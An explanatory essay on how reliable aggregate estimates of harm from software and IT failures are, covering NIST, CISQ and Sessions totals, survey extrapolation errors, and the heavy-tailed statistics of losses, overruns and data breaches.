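# How Credible Are Aggregate Estimates of Harm from Technology Failures?

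## What a total for technology harm measures

An aggregate estimate of harm from technology failures is a single monetary figure for what faulty software, outages and abandoned computer projects cost a country or the world, usually over one year. Companies, industry bodies and government agencies have published such estimates for more than two decades, and some now publish them for artificial intelligence. Most people see only the headline figure, the total that others quote. *Software Failure Costs For 2000 Put At $500 Billion* (2001) reports an early example from Cigital, a software risk management firm, which estimated worldwide losses of $500 billion for 2000.

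A much smaller American figure, $59.5 billion a year, comes from *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), a study that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, commissioned from the Research Triangle Institute (RTI). Roger Sessions estimated the worldwide cost of failed information technology (IT) projects at $6.18 trillion in his blog post *Cost of IT Failure* (2009). In 2012, Gene Kim and Mike Orzen put it at $3 trillion, and InfoQ's *Just How Much Do Failed IT Projects Cost?* (2013) reproduces parts of their arithmetic. Tricentis, a company that sells software-testing tools, published a figure of $1.7 trillion in a press release, *5th annual report demonstrates social media’s impact* (2018), which covers failures that made the news.

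The Consortium for Information & Software Quality (CISQ), which develops standards for measuring software, has issued three totals for the United States. Herb Krasner, a retired professor of software engineering, wrote all three reports: *The Cost of Poor Quality Software in the US* (2018) and two titled *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US*, published in 2021 (covering 2020) and 2022.

The table gives each total as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. The first share comes from NIST. The rest use GDP figures from the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product*.

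| Year | Author | Headline figure | Scope | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | NIST | $59.5 billion | US: bugs that testing finds too late | 0.6% |
| 2009 | Sessions | $6.18 trillion | World: failed IT projects | 10.2% |
| 2012 | Kim and Orzen, in InfoQ | $3 trillion | World: value that less IT waste could create | 4.0% |
| 2018 | Tricentis | $1.7 trillion | World: 606 failures in the news | 2.1% |
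| 2018 | Krasner for CISQ | $2.84 trillion | US: all poor software quality, with technical debt | 13.7% |
| 2020 | Krasner for CISQ | $2.08 trillion | US: all poor software quality, without technical debt | 9.7% |
| 2022 | CISQ | $2.41 trillion | US: as in 2020 | 9.2% |

The American shares alone differ by a factor of more than twenty, and much of that gap comes from differences in scope. RTI estimated what it costs developers and business users, through repair hours, lost transactions and delays, when someone finds a bug later than the moment it arises. The study left out home users and government, as Peter Weiss reported in *Science News*, and it doesn't count cancelled projects. Sessions counted only failed projects, so his total excludes bugs in working systems. Tricentis counted failures that journalists had written about, so its total excludes any that companies kept out of the press.

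Kim and Orzen's $3 trillion figure for 2012 is different because it measures a gain they believed the world was missing, rather than money lost. They started from $1.2 trillion of wasted IT spending, then assumed that firms could halve the waste and that each dollar saved would yield five dollars of value.

CISQ's estimates have the broadest scope, covering failures in operation, failed projects and the upkeep of ageing systems. That scope changed within the series. Krasner's 2018 total included technical debt, the future cost of repairing flaws that developers have left in the code. Without technical debt, the 2018 total is $2.26 trillion, or 10.9 percent of that year's GDP as recorded by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, and most of the apparent fall between 2018 and 2020 disappears. From 2020 to 2022 the total grew by 16 percent in dollars while GDP grew by 22 percent, so on CISQ's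 numbers the cost of poor software quality fell slightly as a share of the economy.

### The general form of an estimate

Behind most of these totals stands some version of one calculation:

**total = number of units × share affected × average loss × multiplier for indirect cost − overlaps**

The units may be companies, projects, employees or, as with Sessions, dollars of GDP. If an estimate covers several categories, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds the results. Overlaps are losses that would otherwise be counted more than once (double counting). The whole calculation depends on a baseline, which economists also call a counterfactual. This is the situation without the failure, against which the analyst measures the harm.

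In a hypothetical country, 20,000 dental practices take appointments through booking software. An analyst surveys 200 of them, and 30 report an outage in the past year, with an average direct loss of $4,000 per affected practice. To extrapolate, or apply the sample result to the whole country, the analyst multiplies it by a scaling factor of 100. This gives 3,000 affected practices and a direct loss of $12 million.

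The analyst then assumes that every dollar of direct loss leads to another $1.50 of indirect loss, mainly from patients who never return. This gives a multiplier of 2.5 and a total of $30 million. But $3 million in repair bills was counted as both direct and indirect loss, and removing the duplicate lowers the total to $27 million.

That sum, $27 million, compares the year with one in which the software never failed. But the practices used to keep paper diaries, and muddled entries in those would have cost them, say, $10 million, so the software's failures cost $17 million more than paper would have. If the best software on the market would have prevented a third of the loss, the harm compared with that product is $9 million. Three analysts could each publish a different one of these figures for the same dentists, all with correct arithmetic, because they chose different comparisons.

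The survey gives some support to the share affected and the average loss, but it covers only 30 practices, and with a heavy tail (a distribution in which a few very large cases make up much of the total), one clinic with a very large loss could shift the average a long way. Attribution, or deciding how much of a loss a given cause is responsible for, is also a problem, since some of those outages may have begun with the internet connection. The $1.50 has no data behind it. Raising it to $5 increases the total before overlaps from $30 million to $72 million, even though no dentist has lost more money. Ranges in real use are wider still. CISQ recalled in 2022 that its first report had put the hidden costs of poor software at 6 to 50 times the observable ones. Applied to the dentists, that range would put the same total between $84 million and $612 million.

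Even the average loss can be less reliable than it looks. In a survey by Tricentis (2026), one in five companies reported that poor software quality cost them up to $5 million a year. An analyst who uses $5 million as the typical loss for these companies is treating the upper limit of a range as its midpoint.

### Losses of different kinds

Indirect costs are losses beyond the immediate damage and repair. If a driver with a flat tyre pays $150 for a new one and misses a day's wages, the tyre is a direct cost and the wages are an indirect one. Sessions defended his allowance for indirect costs by citing the US tax agency, which spent $185 million on a fraud-detection system between 1994 and 2005 and abandoned the project in 2006. A Treasury inspector later found that the agency had paid about $894 million in fraudulent refunds that year because the system was not running. Sessions is surely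 right that the $185 million alone understates the damage. CISQ's list of indirect costs is longer: delays to other projects, customers who leave for good, fines, marketing to repair a reputation, and low staff morale. CISQ concedes that these are much harder to estimate than direct costs.

The $894 million in fraudulent refunds was a full loss to the Treasury, but Sessions presented it as a cost to "the U.S. economy". For the economy, most of the sum was a transfer, which is money that one party loses and another gains, so society as a whole loses less than the victim does. The fines on CISQ's list are also transfers, and so in large part are the sales that a failing company loses to a competitor.

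Adding up lost sales can also count the same loss twice. A bakery that takes $1,000 in a day and pays $400 of it for flour and power has revenue of $1,000 and value added of $600. The World Bank defines GDP as essentially the sum of value added by all producers, which leaves the flour out of the bakery's share because the miller's share already includes it. If a software failure shuts the bakery for a day, an estimate that adds the bakery's $1,000 in lost sales to the miller's lost sales counts the flour twice. Techdirt's *Are IT Failures Costing $6.2 Trillion Per Year?* raised much the same objection to Sessions, arguing that his indirect costs looked like "ripple effects", which can lead to the same dollar being counted two or three times.

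Tricentis described its $1.7 trillion as "lost revenue". The 2.1 percent in the table is therefore only a guide to size and not a true share of GDP, because revenue across an economy adds up to far more than value added. Other descriptions of the loss differ. Krasner wrote in 2018 of "financial losses", and CISQ's 2022 report describes the same $1.7 trillion as a loss "in assets", which are what a company owns on a given day rather than the money it takes in over a year.

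That last difference is between a stock, an amount that exists at one moment, and a flow, an amount per year. A household may owe $200,000 on its mortgage and pay $12,000 a year towards it, but the sum of those figures isn't the cost of anything. Technical debt is a stock, which is why Krasner kept its $1.31 trillion apart from the annual total for 2020. Stocks and flows are easy to confuse. Synopsys, a company that sponsored the CISQ reports, correctly announced the 2020 total as $2.08 trillion in a press release (Synopsys 2021), but its web page for the next edition gives the $2.41 trillion as "up from $1.31 trillion two years ago". Synopsys mistook the debt for the earlier total, which turned a rise of 16 percent into one of 84 percent.

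Gross harm is every loss recorded where a technology failed. Net harm is gross harm minus the losses that would have happened anyway. If a faulty navigation app makes a van 40 minutes late on a day when traffic would have held it up for 30, the gross delay is 40 minutes and the net delay is 10. Net harm depends on the baseline used for comparison, and there is usually more than one to choose from. If the baseline for a family's old car is a car that never breaks down, the net harm from repairs is their full price, but it is much lower if the baseline is any car the family could actually buy.

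RTI's national total of $59.5 billion is the estimated saving if developers could find and remove every bug the instant it arose, which RTI called unattainable. RTI also estimated a saving of $22.2 billion from improvements that industry experts thought feasible. Both numbers appeared in the same press release, and the larger one became the headline figure. Krasner's 2018 report likewise cites a popular definition of the cost of poor software quality as the costs that would disappear if IT systems were perfect.

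### Who commissions the totals, and for what

NIST paid for its study to learn which needs in software testing its own research programmes could meet, so the estimate served as a planning document for a public budget. Linda Hayes soon cited it in *Real Money*, a column for software testers, where she presented the $59.5 billion as "an ally" to readers struggling to make a business case for more testing.

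Most later totals involved a software vendor. Tricentis sells testing tools. CISQ's 2022 report was sponsored by Synopsys, which sells products that search code for defects and security weaknesses, and Undo, which sells a debugger. The report recommends tools for finding and fixing defects, along with wider use of software quality standards, which CISQ itself works on. In 2024, Oxford Economics, in partnership with the software vendor Splunk, estimated that downtime cost the world's 2,000 largest companies $400 billion a year. It reported this total as a share of the companies' profits (9 percent) rather than of world GDP (about 0.4 percent).

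A national total is of little help in setting one company's budget, because a manager cannot work out from it what the company loses or what a new tool would save. Krasner seems to agree, since he urged organisations to measure their own costs and base their business case on those. Regulators need to compare the part of the harm that a proposed rule would remove with the cost of complying with it. Insurers need to know the losses their policies cover and how often very large ones occur, which they cannot learn from a single total for the whole economy.

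A sponsor's interest is more likely to show in the choice of question and in how the figure is later quoted than in errors in the figure itself. Sessions published the largest total in the table on his own blog and stated every rate so that others could dispute it, while the smallest came from an agency that was planning work on the problem the study measured. Krasner called his 2018 total a "potential upper bound" and hoped it would start a discussion, but by 2022 CISQ was writing "at least $2.41 trillion". His accounting scheme covers both the cost of poor software quality and the cost of good software quality, which includes testing, inspection, training and other work to prevent defects. All three CISQ headline figures give only the cost of poor quality, but a buyer who wants to know whether more testing would pay for itself needs both.

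## Scaling survey answers up to a whole economy

NIST's 2002 estimate of $59.5 billion a year rests on questionnaires and interviews with fewer than 300 companies. RTI asked firms in two parts of the economy what software bugs had cost them in 2000. It converted their answers into a cost per employee and multiplied that by most of the country's workforce. The report includes the questionnaires and the tables behind each step, so an outsider can rebuild most of the calculation and test it.

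The two sectors were transport manufacturing (car and aerospace companies) and financial services (mainly banks and credit unions). In each, RTI surveyed the users and developers of one type of software. It asked manufacturers about the programs engineers use to design parts and manage drawings, and banks about the programs that exchange payments electronically.

### Who answered

RTI contacted 976 car and aerospace companies, and 179 (18 percent) completed the questionnaire. It also contacted 1,415 banks and credit unions, and 98 (7 percent) completed it. Only two of the 40 largest financial firms it contacted responded. Coverage looks better when measured by size, because the manufacturers that replied employed about a third of the car industry's workers and 38 percent of those in aerospace, and the banks and credit unions that replied held 14 percent of their sector's deposits and loans.

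A low response rate biases the estimate only if the firms that answer differ from those that don't, and here the bias could go in either direction. RTI believed that banks were reluctant to talk about failures, partly because software is a bank's main advantage over its rivals. If so, the worst-hit firms may not have responded, which would make the estimate too low. But a manager who has just had a bad year with bugs also has more reason to spend half an hour on a questionnaire about them, which would make the estimate too high.

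The evidence from developers is much thinner. Ten makers of design software talked to RTI, but the numbers come from four interviews at three of them. Some of the others treated the data as confidential, but more often they had never collected it. When RTI asked them to estimate where bugs arise and where testers find them, nearly all declined. In the financial sector, NIST lists four developers. RTI based its calculation on the makers of routers and switches, the devices that direct data through a network, and spoke with three of those makers.

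RTI asked users how many major and minor bugs they had encountered in 2000, how many hours they had spent on repairs, what the lost data was worth and how much minor bugs cost them in a year. It also asked about the time they spent choosing and installing software, their maintenance bills and the cost of keeping an old system running as a backup. In the questionnaire's introduction, RTI told manufacturers that it would take about 30 minutes to complete, and banks about 20. In that time a firm could copy figures it already kept but would have to guess the rest.

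One question to developers was also leading. It stated that people widely assume bugs found late are more expensive to repair, then asked how many times more expensive they were. The developers' half of the estimate depends heavily on the answers.

### From answers to a cost per employee

For users, RTI averaged six kinds of cost separately, because many firms could supply only some of them, and then added the averages. The costs were major errors, minor errors, choosing software, installing it, maintaining it and running backup systems. About 40 percent of the manufacturers reported no major errors. RTI suspected that some of them had forgotten their errors or preferred not to discuss them, so it called its estimate conservative. But it is unclear from RTI's description of the averaging whether it counted these firms as zeros. If RTI left them out, the rate for major errors is too high by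 a factor of about 1.6.

RTI calculated separate rates for small and large manufacturers, with the line at 500 employees. Bugs cost small car companies $1,466 per employee and large ones $278. In aerospace the rates were $2,141 and $129. RTI then multiplied each rate by the number of people who worked in firms of that kind and got a total of $1.47 billion for users in the two industries.

Small firms account for 57 percent of that sum, but those that answered the survey employed only about 19,800 people in total. The scaling factor was about 2.5 for large car companies and about 30 for small ones, so the largest share of the estimate comes from the group the survey covered least. The rate for small aerospace companies also includes $1,442 per employee for maintenance, compared with $3.70 for large ones, and a single extreme answer could produce that gap.

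For banks, RTI assumed that the cost of bugs rises with the volume of transactions, but it used a different unit, the cost per million dollars of deposits and loans: $98 for banks and $318 for credit unions. Applied to the sector's $8.7 trillion, these rates gave $1.0 billion. Deposits and loans are balances, however, and don't measure how much money moves through a bank. The method therefore assigns higher bug costs to a bank with large, rarely used savings accounts than to one with smaller balances and many more transactions.

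For developers, RTI started with reports from makers of design software that finding and fixing an average bug took 3.9 hours. It calculated that this would fall to 2.4 hours, a saving of 38 percent, if testers caught every bug in the stage of development where it arose. It then applied the 38 percent to everything these companies spent on testing, including equipment, outside services and customer support. This assumes that all testing work shrinks in proportion to repair time, even running checks that find no bugs.

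The saving was 46 percent for the financial sector's developers. RTI put the annual cost of late detection at about $53,000 per full-time tester in design software and $76,000 in financial software.

### From two sectors to the country

The combined cost to users and developers was $1.84 billion in transport manufacturing and $3.34 billion in financial services, a total of $5.18 billion. The other $54.3 billion of the headline figure, or 91 percent, comes from extrapolating to industries that RTI did not survey. NIST's press release gave the two-sector total once as $5.18 billion and once as $5.85 billion. The report's tables support the lower number, but the extrapolated share is above 90 percent with either.

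To reach the national total, RTI converted the banks' costs back into a rate per employee by dividing the $1.0 billion by 2.77 million workers. That count includes workers at payment clearing houses and other firms outside the user survey, so the rate is probably too low. RTI then multiplied the rate as follows.

| Part of the total | Multiplied by | Cost per head | National cost | Evidence for the rate |
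|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 302,450 full-time testers | $69,945 | $21.2 billion | Interviews at about six developers |
| Users in manufacturing and construction | 25.0 million employees | $459 | $11.5 billion | 179 car and aerospace companies |
| Users in services, including shops and finance | 74.1 million employees | $362 | $26.9 billion | 98 banks and credit unions |
| Total | | | $59.5 billion | |

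Under this method, a restaurant with 20 staff loses $7,240 a year to software bugs, based on a rate RTI derived from banks' payment systems. A building firm with 50 workers loses about $23,000, based on a rate from companies that design cars and aircraft. The service industries account for 45 percent of the headline figure, and that part depends entirely on the survey with the 7 percent response rate.

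Even the two-sector sum is largely extrapolation. At RTI's rates, the 277 user companies that answered would have lost a combined total of roughly $410 million. The estimated national cost to users is $38.3 billion, about 93 times as much.

That multiplication is sound only if the companies that answered resemble the rest of their sector and costs rise in proportion to the number of employees. RTI's results suggest that costs don't rise that way. Small car companies lost five times as much per employee as large ones, and in aerospace the ratio was almost 17. Losses per employee should therefore be higher than the average RTI used in industries made up of small firms, and lower in industries made up of very large ones.

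The most demanding condition is that a worker in an unsurveyed industry loses as much to bugs as one in a bank or a car plant. RTI warned that this might not hold and that the users' figures had "a relatively high degree of uncertainty". The headline figure drops to $46.6 billion if other service workers lose half as much as bank employees, and rises to $85.3 billion if they lose twice as much. The surveys cannot rule out either case because RTI questioned no users in those industries.

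RTI had more confidence in the developers' part of the estimate because it expected the cost per tester to be similar whatever industry the software serves. That is reasonable for pay, and RTI used the same wage in both sectors. But RTI also had to estimate the number of testers. Based on its interviews, it assumed that programmers spend 10 percent of their time on testing and debugging, and software engineers 35 percent. If the engineers' true share were 25 percent, the national total would fall by $4.9 billion.

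RTI weighted the two rates per tester by employment in manufacturing and services, and services employ three times as many people. So about 80 percent of the national rate for developers comes from the financial side, where the data came from a handful of companies that made routers and switches.

The report gives no margin of error for any of this. NIST's range of $22.2 billion to $59.5 billion is not one, because its two ends come from different baselines.

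### Figures that do not add up

Some of the printed numbers look impossible. The most startling is in a table in the NIST report, which gives the average cost of minor bugs at car and aerospace companies as $4,018,588 "per bug". These companies each reported about 70 minor bugs a year, so at that cost each would have lost $282 million a year, a fifth of its average sales.

The $4 million figure is almost certainly mislabeled as the cost of each minor bug, since the questionnaire asked what minor bugs cost the company per year. The matching figure for banks, $3,293, has the same kind of label in its table, but RTI's text describes it as yearly spending. If $4 million is the annual total, each minor bug cost about $57,000, which is still a lot for a problem that the questionnaire defined as needing only a slight correction to files. For large car companies, RTI based the national total on $121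 per employee for all minor errors in a year, or $1.2 million for a firm with 10,000 employees, rather than $4 million per bug.

Minor errors cost more than major ones only at large car companies, where the rates per employee are $121 and $99. Major errors cost more in the other three groups of manufacturers, and at banks and credit unions. The result for large car companies also looks odd, but it is plausible because these are annual totals and companies reported more minor errors than major ones. It suggests that the labels "major" and "minor" are a poor guide to cost.

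The questions about major errors are similarly ambiguous. RTI asked about "the typical major error" and then, in the next question, about repair costs from "the software failure". A respondent could have answered for one failure or for the whole year. Companies with errors reported an average of 40 major ones, so the two readings could lead to cost estimates that differ by a factor of 40.

Other steps are inconsistent with the report's own figures. The table below compares the printed numbers with what the rest of the report implies, and estimates how much each discrepancy would change the $59.5 billion total.

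| Item | Printed figure | Conflicting figure in the report, or implied by it | Effect on the headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix a bug in financial software | 17.4 hours | About 8 hours | None |
| Developers' cost per employee, design software | $4,390 | $2,115 | None |
| Workforce in car and aerospace manufacturing | 3.2 million | 1.8 million in all transport manufacturing | Little or none |
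| Users' cost per employee, car companies | $1,466 (small), $278 (large) | $876 and $241 | $2.7 billion lower |
| Cost of installing software at a bank | $393,500 | About $9,750 | Up to $6 billion lower |
| Time to fix a bug in design software if testers catch it at once | 2.4 hours | 2.1 hours | About $7 billion higher, with the same correction for financial software |

The 17.4 hours cannot be right, because it is meant to be an average of figures no higher than 15.3. But the 46 percent saving RTI reports matches the correct average of about 8 hours, so the mistake does not seem to have affected that calculation. The $4,390 is more than double what the preceding table implies. It inflates the total for transport manufacturing by almost $200 million, but RTI built the national figure from the cost per tester, which is unaffected. The size of the car and aerospace workforce also affects the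 sector total but largely cancels out of the rate per employee.

The remaining discrepancies could affect the headline total. RTI gives different rates for car companies in its text and its table, perhaps because someone updated only one of them, and it uses the higher rates in the total. For banks, the text says installation takes 65 hours a month for two months. At the $75 an hour that RTI used for choosing software, that would cost $9,750, a fortieth of the printed cost. It is unclear whether RTI used the larger figure to calculate the banks' rate, 29 percent of which comes from installation. If it did, that figure also affects the estimate for the whole service sector.

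The last row of the table shows an error in the other direction. When RTI calculated the hours under perfect testing, it used the average repair time for all bugs that testers find at a given stage. That average includes bugs left over from earlier stages, which take longer to fix and which perfect testing would already have caught. Excluding them raises the saving from 38 to 47 percent in design software and from 46 to 62 percent in financial software. If all three are real errors, correcting them would lower the total by less than $2 billion, but only because they happen to offset one another.

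### What the estimate leaves out

RTI documented its method well enough for others to find these problems, and it listed the study's limits at the end of the report. Correcting for several of those limits would raise the figure. The national total leaves out 27.2 million employees in government, transport, utilities and mining, because RTI thought they used computers too differently from the industries it included. Adding them at the service sector's rate of $362 per employee would raise the total by $9.9 billion, including $7.2 billion from government.

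Besides household losses, the total omits fatal failures, such as faults in airbags or antilock brakes. For banks, RTI counted what bugs cost the bank but not what delays and wrong transactions cost its customers. The surveys also covered only one family of software in each sector, so the estimate excludes failures in other programs, such as a carmaker's payroll software.

It's hard to say whether these omissions outweigh the likely overestimates, since most of them haven't been quantified, but they do show that the $59.5 billion estimate is not obviously too high. RTI noted that the two sectors represented 5 percent of the U.S. economy and wrote that the national estimates "should be considered approximations only", meant mainly to illustrate how large the problem might be.

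NIST was less cautious when it publicised the figure. In a short summary of the study, it still called the national figure "approximate", but it justified the extrapolation by pointing to similarities across industries, particularly in the labour costs of software testing. Those similarities support the $21.2 billion for developers but have little bearing on the $38.3 billion for users, which depends on what bugs cost in shops, hospitals and building firms. NIST opened its press release by stating that bugs cost the economy "an estimated $59.5 billion annually". The surveys can support a rough figure in the tens of billions if the two sectors are at all typical, but nothing as exact as $59.5 billion.

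## Why a few large losses decide the total

Even if the companies in NIST's survey had perfectly represented their industries, their average loss could have been far from the true average. A small sample is enough to estimate average height well, because one adult is rarely twice as tall as another. But one company's loss can be ten thousand times another's, so the average depends mostly on how many of the very largest losses the sample happens to include and whether respondents reported those losses accurately.

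Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft used this point to attack surveys of cybercrime losses in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Cybercrime overlaps only partly with software failure, but analysts often estimate losses from both by asking a sample what it lost and scaling up to the whole population.

### How one answer can add a billion dollars

Losses from cybercrime are at least as concentrated as wealth in the United States, where the richest 1 percent and the poorest 90 percent of households each held about a third of the total. A representative sample of 1,000 households would include about 900 from which to estimate one third of the wealth, but only ten from which to estimate another third. Most people lose nothing to cybercrime, so the sample of losses is even smaller. If 2 percent of 1,000 people surveyed are victims, the whole estimate comes from 20 people. If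 their losses are as unequal as US wealth, one of them accounts for about half of the estimate.

Usually nobody checks what that person said. In a 1983 Federal Reserve survey, one wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion, or 10 percent, to the estimated wealth of American households. Mistakes like this in reported losses don't cancel out, because a respondent can overstate a loss without limit but can understate it only down to zero.

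Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with surveys of sexual behaviour, where men's and women's answers can be checked against each other. Men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, although the two averages must be equal in a closed population with as many men as women. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers. If a man who has had 50 partners claims 100, it takes 16 men with the median number of partners, each reporting half his true number, to offset the exaggeration.

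Scaling survey results up to a whole population then magnifies the error. In a New York Times article, *The Cybercrime Wave That Wasn't* (2012), the two researchers described a hypothetical survey of 5,000 people used to estimate losses for 200 million. Each respondent represents 40,000 people, so one false claim of $25,000 adds $1 billion to the total.

They wrote that such an error can't be cancelled. When the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the passage in his 2012 blog post *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, a reader correctly objected that a victim who hides a real loss of $25,000 would cancel it exactly. But the asymmetry remains, because only victims can understate a loss, while anyone in the sample can invent one. If 1 percent of the 5,000 are victims, 50 people can err in either direction and 4,950 can err only upwards.

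In slides for their paper, Florêncio and Herley combine several errors in an invented survey of gambling. They suppose that 230 million people actually won a total of $23 million last week. A sample with twice the proper share of gamblers raises the estimate to $46 million. If gamblers are also ten times as likely to answer, the estimate reaches $460 million, and if they exaggerate fivefold, $2.3 billion. Then one respondent falsely claims to have won $1 million, which brings the estimate to $48 billion. An ordinary margin of error covers only chance variation in who gets into the sample.

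### The surveys they examined

The clearest real case is a telephone survey of 4,917 adults by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. In its *2006 Identity Theft Survey Report* (2007), the agency estimated that identity thieves had obtained $15.6 billion. It excluded one answer of $999,999, because the person was describing stolen intellectual property, and another of $485,000, because it did not fit the rest of the interview. Including the $485,000 alone would have raised the total to $27.9 billion, with each dollar of that answer adding about $25,000 to the estimate. Florêncio and Herley calculate that including both answers would have more than tripled the total, to about $53 billion.

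The FTC's previous survey, in 2003, excluded nobody and produced a total of $47.6 billion. Florêncio and Herley took the gap between the two totals as a sign that the estimates were extremely noisy, unless losses had collapsed. A third explanation is that the FTC had also changed how it recorded amounts and treated joint accounts, and it warned that the totals were not comparable as a result.

Other surveys had even fewer victims. The research firms Javelin and Gartner each surveyed 4,000 people about phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or account details. Javelin found only about three people who had lost money to it, and Gartner found about 128 victims in 2006. Florêncio and Herley argue that Gartner's victimisation rates were about ten times too high, probably because victims were more willing than non-victims to respond. They wrote in their newspaper article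 that one or two people seemed to account for 90 percent of the estimate in some surveys.

Most of the surveys published only a mean or a total, so the two researchers could measure how concentrated the losses were in only a handful of them. They showed that the published totals were unreliable, but they had no better total. A later review, *Sizing cybercrime* (2016), still described the size of the problem as unknown.

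### The mathematics of a heavy tail

The standard model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest loss, the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is

**P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α**

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. (Some authors quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is larger by one. All values here are tail indices.)

Losses twice as large are 2^α times as rare, so each doubling in size changes their contribution to the average by a factor of 2^(1−α). If α is above 1, the contributions shrink with each doubling and add up to a finite mean, αm/(α−1). If α is 1 or less, they never shrink, and there is no finite mean.

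The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is finite only if α is above 2, because doubling a loss quadruples its square and the factor becomes 2^(2−α). When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is not, so the usual formula for a margin of error, which relies on the variance, fails.

The average also becomes accurate slowly as the sample grows. Among *n* losses, about one will exceed m·n^(1/α), so that is the typical size of the largest. When α is below 2, losses of that size add more error to the total than the variation among all the others. Dividing by *n* gives their effect on the average, so its error shrinks roughly as n^−(1−1/α). With a finite variance, the error shrinks as n^−1/2, so four times the data halves it. At α = 1.2 the exponent is only one sixth, so halving the error takes 2^6, or 64, times the data, which means surveying 64,000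 companies instead of 1,000.

The same exponent, α, also determines how concentrated the losses are. The largest fraction *P* of cases makes up P^(1−1/α) of the total. For the three cybercrime datasets in the table, the tail index is that of a Pareto distribution with the same ratio of mean to median as the data.

| Tail index α | Example | Mean ÷ median | Share of the top 1% | Sample needed to halve the error | Samples with a mean that is too low |
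|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.057 | Complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center | 9.7 | 78% | about 400,000 times | 95% |
| 1.146 | Gartner's phishing survey, 2007 | 4.3 | 56% | about 230 times | 87% |
| 1.173 | FTC's identity theft survey, 2006 | 3.8 | 51% | about 110 times | 85% |
| 1.2 | | 3.4 | 46% | 64 times | 83% |
| 1.32 | US household wealth | 2.4 | 33% | 17 times | 76% |
| 1.5 | | 1.9 | 22% | 8 times | 67% |
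| 3 | | 1.2 | 5% | 4 times | about half |

Florêncio and Herley attributed only 30 percent of the losses in the FTC survey to the top 1 percent. They seem to have mixed up two ratios. They describe their figure of 4.12 for US wealth as the mean divided by the median, but it matches the mean divided by the smallest value on their fitted curve. Using the median throughout raises the top 1 percent's share of the FTC losses to 51 percent, which strengthens their case.

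A finite variance doesn't remove the problem either. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, found that a Pareto sample with α = 3 needs 543 observations to give an average as stable as 30 observations from a bell curve. He estimated that the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total, requires more than a billion times as many observations.

### Most samples come out too low

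False answers push an estimate up, but a heavy tail makes most surveys with truthful answers underestimate the average. At α = 1.2, the largest 1 in 1,000 losses make up 32 percent of the true average. A sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and its average is then typically about a third too low.

In large samples, the probability that the average is too low approaches 1/α, as the last column of the table shows. At α = 1.2, about five surveys in six will underestimate the loss. The sixth will include a giant loss and overestimate by enough to make the average over many surveys about right, but an analyst with only one survey doesn't benefit from that averaging.

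The two errors bias the total in opposite directions, and a headline figure doesn't show which one was larger. Florêncio and Herley stress the upward error, and their reasons are good where victims are rare and nobody checks the answers, as in a telephone survey of consumers. Their reasons are weaker for a survey of companies that copy their losses from their accounts, where missing the largest cases may be the bigger risk.

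### Overruns on IT projects

Researchers who study IT projects have the advantage of budgets and recorded costs. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, compared the two for 1,471 projects, 92 percent of them from public agencies. The average overrun was 27 percent, but one in six projects were what they called black swans, and these had an average overrun of 200 percent.

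One sixth of 200 percent is 33 percent, which is more than the entire 27 percent average. If these are simple averages across projects, the other five sixths must have averaged about 8 percent under budget. An analyst who expected each project to run 27 percent over would be wrong about nearly all of them. *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector projects, shows a similar pattern, in which the typical project met its budget but 18 percent went over by an average of 130 percent.

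Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues later collected data on 5,392 IT projects for *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), including both estimated and actual costs for 4,677. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The most extreme overrun was on a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That one project accounts for about 7 percent of the sample's average overrun, although the money involved was trivial.

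Different projects dominate the total in dollars. The most expensive private project and the most expensive public one together make up 23 percent of the $56.5 billion that all the projects cost. An average of percentages and a total in dollars can therefore depend on entirely different cases, and multiplying national IT spending by an average percentage overrun mixes the two.

The researchers then fitted a Pareto tail to the overruns. For projects that cost more than twice their estimate, α was 1.3, so halving the error in the average would take 20 times as many projects. By their formula, a study with ten times as many projects should also expect a worst overrun about six times as large, so small studies tend to understate the risk.

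But the estimate of α depends on where the tail begins. It was 2.2 when Flyvbjerg and colleagues included every project over budget, which would give a finite variance, but it fell below 1 when they started the tail anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimated cost. The data support the claim that the average overrun is unstable and that an analyst shouldn't build a total on it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues went too far in concluding that the average "does not exist". A mean is infinite only if the tail stays that heavy at ever larger values, and their estimates of α rose above 1 again when they started the tail later.

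The projects in their sample probably went better than IT projects in general. Only 29 of the 367 firms they contacted agreed to take part, and the data exclude cancelled projects, which matter most for estimating the cost of failed IT.

### Data breaches

Data breaches have an even heavier tail. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost personal records. The sizes of incidents above about 70,000 records followed a Pareto tail with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The result was similar for businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions. The largest incident, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million records.

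With α below 1, more data makes the average larger instead of steadier. On this model, ten times as many incidents would give an average about 2.7 times as high. Doubling the length of the record also multiplies the total by about 2.7, even if breaches become no more frequent, because a longer period is more likely to include an enormous one. Someone comparing a short early record with a longer later one could mistake this for a worsening trend.

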